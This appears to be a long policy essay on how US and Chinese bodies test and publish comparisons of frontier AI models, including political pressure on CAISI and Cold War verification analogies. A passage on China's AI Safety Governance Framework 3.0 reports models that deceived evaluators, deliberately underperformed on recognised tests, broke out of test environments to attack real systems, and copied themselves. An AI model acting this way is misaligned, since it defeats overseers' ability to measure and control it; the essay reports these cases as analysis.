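CAISI published the V4 Pro report on 1 May 2026, about two weeks before Trump went to Beijing. It had tested the model in April and would probably have published at about the same time without the trip, though it would be easy to read a motive into the date.

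Comparing delays across reports is more informative than looking at a single date. The Kimi K3 assessment, which showed the most striking American lead, came out much faster than the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2, but it was also the smallest of the three. Three reports are too few to show a pattern either way.

The evidence that officials restricted publication is much stronger. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. The story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models for the government.

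The executive order Trump signed on 2 June may explain the halt. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, described its terms in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser could help an attacker. Budd supported the NSA's role, but he also praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

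A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. The Journal's sources described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought that Cairncross wanted more control over evaluations and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. If their account is right, CAISI's findings about China may have had nothing to do with the halt.

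The halt was also incomplete. NIST released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Officials may have lifted the restriction for a time, made exceptions for Chinese models, or never meant it to cover them. None has said publicly which is true. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

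Officials have been secretive about the wider testing programme too. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the White House had completed its voluntary framework for testing advanced models by early August but had not said what was in it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. The framework mainly concerns American models, so this is weak evidence about how officials treat findings on Chinese ones. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from learning the rules and checking whether officials follow them.

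### Directors, money and the White House

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign as CAISI's director after four days in the job. According to the Journal's story, some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, but Collins and SC Media describe only a resignation. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

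Burns had been at the centre too briefly to have published anything that officials disliked. But his removal showed his colleagues how quickly the White House could dismiss them, which might make them cautious. The V4 Pro report still came out about a week after the dismissal became public, and it included the unwelcome finding on cost.

CAISI is also small and has little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources,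 partly because private companies pay such experts much more. A small staff that depends on yearly funding is easier to pressure than a large one with a secure budget, but this is not evidence that anyone has pressured CAISI.

In October, news broke that the White House planned to take closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

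The Associated Press then reported, citing two former government officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

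Both stories rely on anonymous sources, but the basic claim of closer White House supervision is fairly solid because one source was a White House official defending the plan and the others were former officials talking to a reporter about the centre's independence. The stories don't establish that the three officials have moved or that anyone has altered a finding. Critics told the Associated Press they were worried that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings. So far, there is public evidence of muting but not of altering.

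There are good arguments for bringing the testers closer to policymakers. Other people told the Associated Press that doing so could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence from a distance. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that its work had little effect on the decision. Sherman Kent wrote in 1949 that analysts lose their objectivity when they are too close to policymakers, but answer questions nobody is asking when they are too far away.

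The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is weak evidence of political pressure on the centre in particular, because on 29 September Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The Pentagon also renamed its AI office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST announced on its website that it was updating its wording to comply, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. In the Navy's version of the policy, the new term covers everything the old one did, so a "super intelligence" evaluation need not involve a more capable model.

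A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Transformer argues that the bill would help insulate the centre from politics. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a director could still fear dismissal and a finished report could go unpublished. Congressional questions are a weak substitute for formal protection. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint concerns the whole department and doesn't mention the centre.

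### Who would want which answer

Different people in Washington want different findings about Chinese AI. Lutnick wants customers to choose American AI, so a finding that DeepSeek is weak helps him. A finding that Chinese AI is far behind American AI also helps officials who want to claim that chip export controls are working.

Other officials and legislators benefit if China looks threatening, including the House chairmen who want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. Security agencies and the testers can ask for larger budgets if the danger is greater. Both groups can use the same finding. One official can cite an eight-month lag as proof of American dominance, while another cites it as a warning that little time remains.

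American AI developers want customers to believe that their models are far ahead, but they also want the government to act against cheap Chinese competitors, which is easier to justify if those competitors are close behind. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources. The company may value the centre's expertise, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer CAISI to security agencies that might delay its releases, and CAISI's tables rank OpenAI's models first.

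Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. An assessment would support his case if it found that Chinese laboratories were catching up despite the controls, or that their models posed little danger.

During a détente, officials may prefer to publish nothing. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the AI talks with China, and under the June order he also shares responsibility for the classified benchmarks. This gives him a conflict of interest, because he helps supervise evaluations whose publication could disrupt his own negotiations. There is no public evidence that he has held back a finding for this reason. The government as a whole has not stayed silent, since the three agencies made their distillation accusation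 about two weeks before Xi's visit.

Outside estimates can help show whether one of these interests has influenced an assessment. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* put the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind US models. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is at the long end of that range, which would be expected if officials wanted China to look weak. But CAISI's tests were also harder than most, which could explain the larger gap, and UK AISI, which doesn't answer to the White House, found V4 Pro similarly far behind in long cyberattacks. The British result makes a political explanation less likely, though the two institutes work closely together and could share some mistakes.

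### Three earlier cases

American intelligence has a longer record on which to test these signs. In 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap" that such forecasts implied. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers.

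The signs of pressure were there beforehand. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest numbers, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the money for new missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. But the analysts also had little evidence, since spy planes had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many people also read the 1958 figure, an estimate of what the Soviets could build, as a forecast of what they would build. A reader who noticed the Air Force's interest would have been right to distrust its figures, but finding the true number took a count. For AI, the closest equivalent to such a count is downloading an open-weight model, and there is no equivalent for a model still inside a laboratory.

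By the 1970s critics were making the opposite complaint, that the CIA underestimated the Soviet Union. They had some grounds, since the agency's forecasts in the 1960s had been too low. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let outside panels reassess the secret evidence. The most famous panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions and became known as Team B.

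The organisers filled the panel with people who already thought the CIA was too optimistic, and the panel concluded the same. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. No evidence could have changed the mind of a panel that reasoned this way. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion.

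Team B shows that a second opinion is worth little if someone chooses the reviewers for their views. The panel on Soviet missile accuracy had a narrower technical question and drew far less criticism. A second test of a Chinese model is most useful when the second group has its own funding and both groups make claims that measurements could prove wrong. UK AISI comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a committee of known hawks or doves would.

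In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote their estimate in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on war. The State Department's analysts rejected the nuclear judgment, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. The CIA then published a short version that dropped many of the qualifications and didn't reveal which agencies disagreed. The differences between the two versions were the clearest sign of trouble, but the public couldn't see them because the full estimate was secret.

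The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgments. A presidential commission agreed in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism about the accepted view.

Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East, thought the inquiries had looked for the wrong thing. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had already decided on war and influenced analysts by repeatedly asking for material that supported its case, such as links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Analysts knew which papers their readers would welcome. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner also found that pressure was indirect. He argued that leaders are most likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly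 committed to a contested policy and need support for it at home.

The strongest objection to Pillar and Rovner is that honest analysts could have made the same mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger Iraqi nuclear programme than the agencies had expected, so analysts had reason to fear underestimating it again. Foreign intelligence services that did not answer to an American president also suspected that Iraq had hidden weapons. Pressure and honest error probably both contributed, but the inquiries had no way to measure how much each did.

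Given the Iraq case, a sincere statement from every CAISI tester that nobody had ordered a change would be reassuring but not conclusive. Rovner's argument also suggests that suspicion should be greatest when a finding would contradict what leaders have said publicly. Lutnick has said that American AI dominates, and Trump has ranked the United States first and China second, so a test showing a Chinese model in the lead would embarrass both of them. The absence of such a finding would be the hardest to interpret, because it could reflect either the models' actual performance or political pressure.

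### How much a suspicious listener should believe

A listener who can't find out whether anyone pressured the testers can still use probability to decide how much to believe them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model is far behind. A fair but imperfect evaluator reports "far behind" in 80% of cases where that is true and 20% of cases where it is false, so the report should raise her estimate to 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. An evaluator who wants China to look weak makes the same report in 95% of true cases and 80% of false ones, so the report should raise her estimate only to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54%.

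Now suppose the second evaluator reports that the model is close. He does so in only 5% of the cases where it is far behind and in 20% of the cases where it is close. The listener should now be 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%, sure that it is close, just as she should be after the same report from the fair evaluator. If the biased evaluator wrongly reported "close" in only 1% of the cases where the model is far behind, she should be 95% sure. A finding against the evaluator's interest counts for more because he would rarely publish it without strong evidence.

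By this reasoning, a listener who thinks that CAISI leans towards American products should give more weight to V4 Pro's lower cost than to its eight-month lag. But a cheap Chinese model also supports warnings about China's growing reach, so the finding suits some people in Washington. Suppose the listener knows the evaluator is biased but thinks he is equally likely to want China to look weak or strong. If the two biases are symmetrical, he reports "far behind" 57.5% of the time when it is true and 42.5% of the time when it is false, so that report raises her belief that China is far behind from 50% to only 57.5%. A report of "close" moves her just as little in the other direction. A finding against interest therefore loses most of its advantage when the listener doesn't know which way the pressure runs.

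Choosing which unbiased tests to publish can make a result as uninformative as bias can. If the fair evaluator runs ten independent tests, he might publish one that shows a large gap whenever any does. Even when the model is really close, at least one of the ten will show a large gap 89% of the time. The published result should then raise the listener's belief in a large gap from 50% to only 53%, although nobody has altered a score. Real benchmarks overlap, so selection would usually weaken the evidence less. This is why it matters whether CAISI really fixed its set of tests in advance.

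An evaluator's silence can also be evidence. If the listener knew that the fair evaluator had tested a model and that he published only reports of "far behind", hearing nothing should make her 80% sure that the model was close. She can't reason this way about CAISSI's silence since the summer, because she doesn't know which Chinese models it has tested, and the restriction reported in June applied to its model assessments in general, whatever they found.

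## What China publishes, and how it reads American findings

China has no close counterpart to CAISI. Its regulators review services before launch, a standards committee writes guidance, and research institutes test frontier models and publish most of the comparisons between Chinese and American ones. Chinese officials can compare the institutes' results with CAISI's. No Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have published its own test of American models.

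### Who tests models in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, including generative AI. A company may have to complete a security assessment and register such a service before launching it to the public in mainland China. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. These reviews have legal force, but they mostly cover the content a model might produce for its users. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the authorities still concentrate on information security and content control. A foreign reader can therefore learn very little from an approval about whether a model can break into a browser.

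*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that China hasn't approved any American models for domestic use, so the reviews have had no reason to cover them. American developers also bar users in China, though many Chinese researchers get around this through foreign proxy services. CAISI can download most of the leading Chinese models, but a Chinese ministry that published scores for Claude or GPT would probably have to explain how it got access. That may be one reason none has.

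The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, comes closest to being a government tester. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publicises results. In July 2025 it released safety grades for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT doesn't name most of the models in its results. For instance, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often under attack, but didn't identify the model. Readers can't check the result, as with the unnamed American models in the Kimi K3 assessment.

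The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris, is harder to classify. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts it among the world's government-backed safety institutes, while *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says prominent experts created it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would soon replace it as China's main representative on AI safety abroad. None of the evaluations described below appeared under its name.

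Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore, is independent of the state. Its monitoring platform tracks 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

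### Chinese tests of models from both countries

The most detailed Chinese comparison comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests for the first edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published an update under the same title with eight Chinese and five American models, ten of which they scored on cyberattack.

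The cyber test, PACEbench, has 32 tasks built on real security holes. In 17 of them the model attacks a single vulnerable machine. Seven use several machines, usually with some secure ones mixed in, so the model first has to work out which to attack. In five it must break into one machine to reach the next, and in the last three a web firewall protects the target. Every model worked inside the same attack software and had five attempts at each task. It could take up to 80 steps on the single-machine tasks and 150 on the others. The laboratory combined the results as follows:

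overall score = 0.2 × single + 0.3 × mixed + 0.3 × chained + 0.2 × firewalled

| Model | Country | Single | Mixed | Chained | Firewalled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
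| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | US | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

A Chinese laboratory put two American models well ahead of every Chinese one, in the field where CAISI also finds a large American lead. But the report has faults that a Chinese expert would raise if CAISI had published it. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any firewall, while their table shows one success each for three models. If the text is right, Claude's overall score falls to 0.268 and GPT-5.2's to 0.213, which cuts GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max from 0.090 to 0.023. Liu and colleagues also call Seed-OSS the worst performer, though Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower.

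The scoring rule doesn't match the table either. Under the rule, each task counts as 1 or 0, so a score on seven tasks has to be a multiple of one seventh (0.14), and 0.05 is not. The scores in that column fit a count out of 19, and the scores for the chained tasks fit a count out of 15. The testers probably gave credit for each machine or flag captured, which would be a sensible method but is not the one they describe.

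The sample is also small. Claude solved ten of the 17 single-machine tasks and Qwen3-max solved six. If the tasks are independent, that gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Grok-4 succeeded only once, far less often than a small model like Seed-OSS, so a refusal or a fault in the setup seems more likely than a lack of ability. The laboratory presumably had to use the public versions of the closed American models, with their safeguards on, which could have lowered their scores. CAISI avoids this problem when it tests American models, because their developers switch off their screening for its capability tests.

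The American lead in the Shanghai result is believable mainly because British and American testers, using other tasks, also found one. The result doesn't deserve extra weight for going against national pride, because the laboratory was measuring danger, and a high score means that a model is better at attacking computers. A Chinese official could cite the same table as evidence that American AI threatens Chinese networks.

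The other large Chinese comparison measures safety rather than capability. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 Chinese and American models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five jailbreak methods. They work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. The Claude models were the safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind, while Gemini and Llama were less consistent under attack.

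This seems to conflict with NIST's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, but Tong and colleagues tested a newer DeepSeek model, V3.2, and their ranking averages over many risks unrelated to helping criminals. They also found that a version of V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary one. They have published the benchmark, so CAISI could run it to check the ranking.

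### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The CAC does much of its technical work through a standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). On 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump received Xi at the White House, TC260 released the third edition of its framework for AI safety. Two CAC-linked institutes, other research bodies and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

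TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It describes models that deliberately did worse after recognising a test, and others that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores. It says such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no companies. The attack on real systems closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so at least some of the committee's evidence probably comes from American disclosures. Chinese companies publish less about such incidents. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in the Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found at least 20 studies in which agents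 running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Reuters found no case of an escape to the wider internet, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cautioned that Chinese incidents might go unreported.

TC260's framework is guidance that asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to enter a laboratory or see a model before release, as Zhao explained to The Indian Express. The binding rules let regulators inspect a company but don't provide for independent evaluators based there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such evaluators, but American regulations don't require them either. China may go further on software agents, since it has begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for them, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

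The committee's list of risks also includes complaints about the United States. The committee says outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards of closed models, and the leading American models are closed, though it acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models. Under supply-chain risks, it lists countries' use of export controls to cut others off from chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, calls this the most notable clause because it treats American technology policy as an AI safety risk. Chinese negotiators could therefore raise chip controls in a dialogue on AI safety and cite their own framework as the reason.

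### How China answers American findings

Chinese officials readily agree that advanced AI is dangerous. On 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to warnings from American AI researchers by calling for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A day earlier, when Reuters asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security, the ministry's spokesman said that spreading such "threat narratives" would only disrupt global governance. The ministry accepted that all countries share a risk from AI but rejected a claim that singled out China, and it did not dispute a test score in either reply.

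On distillation, the Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' accusation baseless and defended the practice as normal. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes an objection made a week earlier by Wang Shouyang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argue that American researchers separate "illicit" from legitimate distillation to create a pretext for restrictions. The distinction could be a pretext even if Chinese firms used disguised accounts as the agencies say. The ministry offered no more public evidence for its denial than the agencies did for their claim that the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness". Releasing the firms' training records, which would show how much American output they used, would be far more persuasive than a denial.

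Wang's team also told Gao and Huang that publishing "risk reports" about Chinese models is a typical way to frighten companies into avoiding them. The article has some good evidence that certain Americans want this. It cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source described a push to highlight possible back doors in Chinese models instead of banning them. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who recommended creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around the models. Citing Lutnick's sales pitch for American AI would have strengthened the case.

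A finding can be true even if it serves someone's interests. Chinese critics could best show that an American test of an open-weight model is wrong by rerunning it, which they can do for CAISI's public benchmarks. Some Chinese results point the same way as the American ones. CAICT placed two of the 15 Chinese models it graded in its high-risk category, and researchers at Peking University found that a short question about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly, as ChinAI reports. Neither group had any obvious interest in helping American companies sell their products.

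At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is plausible, because thorough testing uses a lot of computing power. But export controls are now one of China's main grievances, and the argument helps anyone who wants them lifted. A laboratory could support it by publishing how much computing power it uses for safety tests and which tests it has dropped. Asia Society also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance issue rather than a research priority, and more chips would not necessarily change that.

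Chinese authorities have also warned against American products. MacCarthy writes that they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that supposedly allow American surveillance. A weak version of this claim is true of nearly any hosted model, since the company that runs it can usually read what users type. The more serious claim is that a hidden flaw gives the American government access. A security researcher could look for such a flaw by recording what Anthropic's software sends from a test computer, and the authorities could publish it so that others could confirm it. Without such evidence, the warning deserves the same caution as the House committees' finding about hidden behaviour in Chinese models. Both governments say the other side's products may contain something dangerous, and both have domestic companies that would gain if customers believed them.

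The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has a stronger case. He wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. That account mentions no Chinese test, and Chen's ministry benefits when people fear foreign attacks. But CAISI's own results show that Mythos Preview can build working exploits for a widely used browser, so a reader can accept Chen's claim about what the models can do without trusting his ministry. The tests don't show whether the United States intends to use the models against China.

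### Liu Chong's proposal: levels instead of a line

Some Chinese experts are considering how the US and Chinese governments could discuss AI risks without first agreeing on whose tests are right. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response instead of a fixed red line. CICIR's affiliation makes officials more likely to read his proposal, but doesn't make it government policy.

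Measurement error is one argument for his graded levels. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, in its first report and at 24.4% in the joint report with UK AISI. If the governments had drawn a red line at 23%, the same model would have been below it one week and above it the next, and each side would have had a strong incentive to argue for the test setup it preferred. Graded levels have boundaries too, but crossing one might only oblige a government to notify the other or run further tests, so an error would matter less. The governments could also use the levels to decide which incidents are serious enough for the new communication channel.

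The weakness is that a government can always argue for the lower level. A red line is useful because it's hard to reinterpret when a model turns out to be profitable or militarily valuable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps red lines for outcomes that nobody should accept and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. Concordia AI wrote this framework with Z.ai, whose models CAISI has tested. Tse and colleagues also argue that the warnings should come earlier for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

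Liu's idea fits official Chinese practice fairly well. Framework 3.0 already sorts AI risks into five levels, according to OhmyNews. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to the CAC, has proposed cross-border warnings based on shared evaluation tools. But the governments would find it easier to agree on the wording of each level than to decide which level a particular model had reached, which would require evidence that both accept.

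## How a rival government could check a finding

Between 1981 and 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a limit on the size of nuclear tests. The Soviet government rejected the charge, which rested mainly on seismic waves that American monitors had recorded outside the Soviet Union. A Chinese official faces a similar claim when reading that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind. In both cases a government measured its rival's technology and converted the readings with a formula it had developed itself.

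### Why the American formula overstated Soviet yields

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't approve it until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were keeping to it.

The estimation method had two steps, as described by van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. Seismologists first worked out a magnitude from the P waves, which are usually the first waves to reach a seismic station:

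magnitude = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + *C*

*A* is the height of the largest wave in nanometres, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. They averaged the result over many stations and converted it into a yield *Y* in kilotons:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log *Y* + bias correction

They took *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, mainly American ones in Nevada. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath other test sites. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and absorbs much less, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

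If an analyst leaves out the correction, she overstates the yield by this factor:

overstatement = 10^(bias ÷ *b*)

*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* estimated the magnitude bias at about 0.35 units for the Soviet Arctic site and found it nearly identical for eastern Kazakhstan. Seismologists later fitted a slope of 0.75 for magnitude against the logarithm of yield at the Kazakh site. Left uncorrected, the bias would have inflated yield estimates there by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 440 kilotons.

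Surface waves offered an independent check, because the hot rock barely weakens them. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) compared P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. The Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did.

In 1977 the American government adopted a correction of 0.2. Its scientific panel had chosen a low figure to avoid missing a violation, according to van der Vink and Paine. If the true bias was between 0.35 and 0.40, a legal 150-kiloton test looked like one of 240 to 280 kilotons even after this correction.

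The estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent methods. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But repeating the measurement does not reduce a bias in one direction.

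The correction removed the evidence for large Soviet violations, but seismology alone couldn't rule out small ones. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest explosions they studied at the Kazakh site. They thought small errors in the formula could explain the excess over the treaty limit.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The first explosion was in Nevada. The second was at Shagan River in Kazakhstan on 14 September (Ringdal and Fyen, 1988).

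The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable. They calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. The Reagan administration said that this was more accurate than seismology, but for yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

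In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit of 150. Soviet seismic stations measured 140, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty, and it was probably right, since a reading of 160 is well within CORRTEX's claimed margin of error for a 150-kiloton explosion. But the Americans were now asking for the same allowance for error that they had often refused the Soviets.

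In June 1988 the governments also exchanged data on past tests. A seismologist who knows the true yields of a few explosions at a site can fit a yield formula to that site instead of using one from Nevada. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many explosions, and van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with estimates from seismic waves recorded in Norway. All four agreed to within about 30%, which matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. In its next compliance report, the United States no longer accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. The Cold War was also ending, so better measurement doesn't fully explain the change.

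A government can demand better checks because it doesn't want an agreement. CORRTEX requires a cable installed before the test, so it can't detect secret nuclear tests and couldn't help police a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted it partly for this reason. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a ban, but a Pentagon official described the same motive after leaving office.

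### Where the comparison fails

V4's test scores are like the seismic readings, and the conversion to months is like the yield formula. A testing program that happened to suit American models would introduce an error that repeating the test wouldn't remove, as the hot rock under Nevada did.

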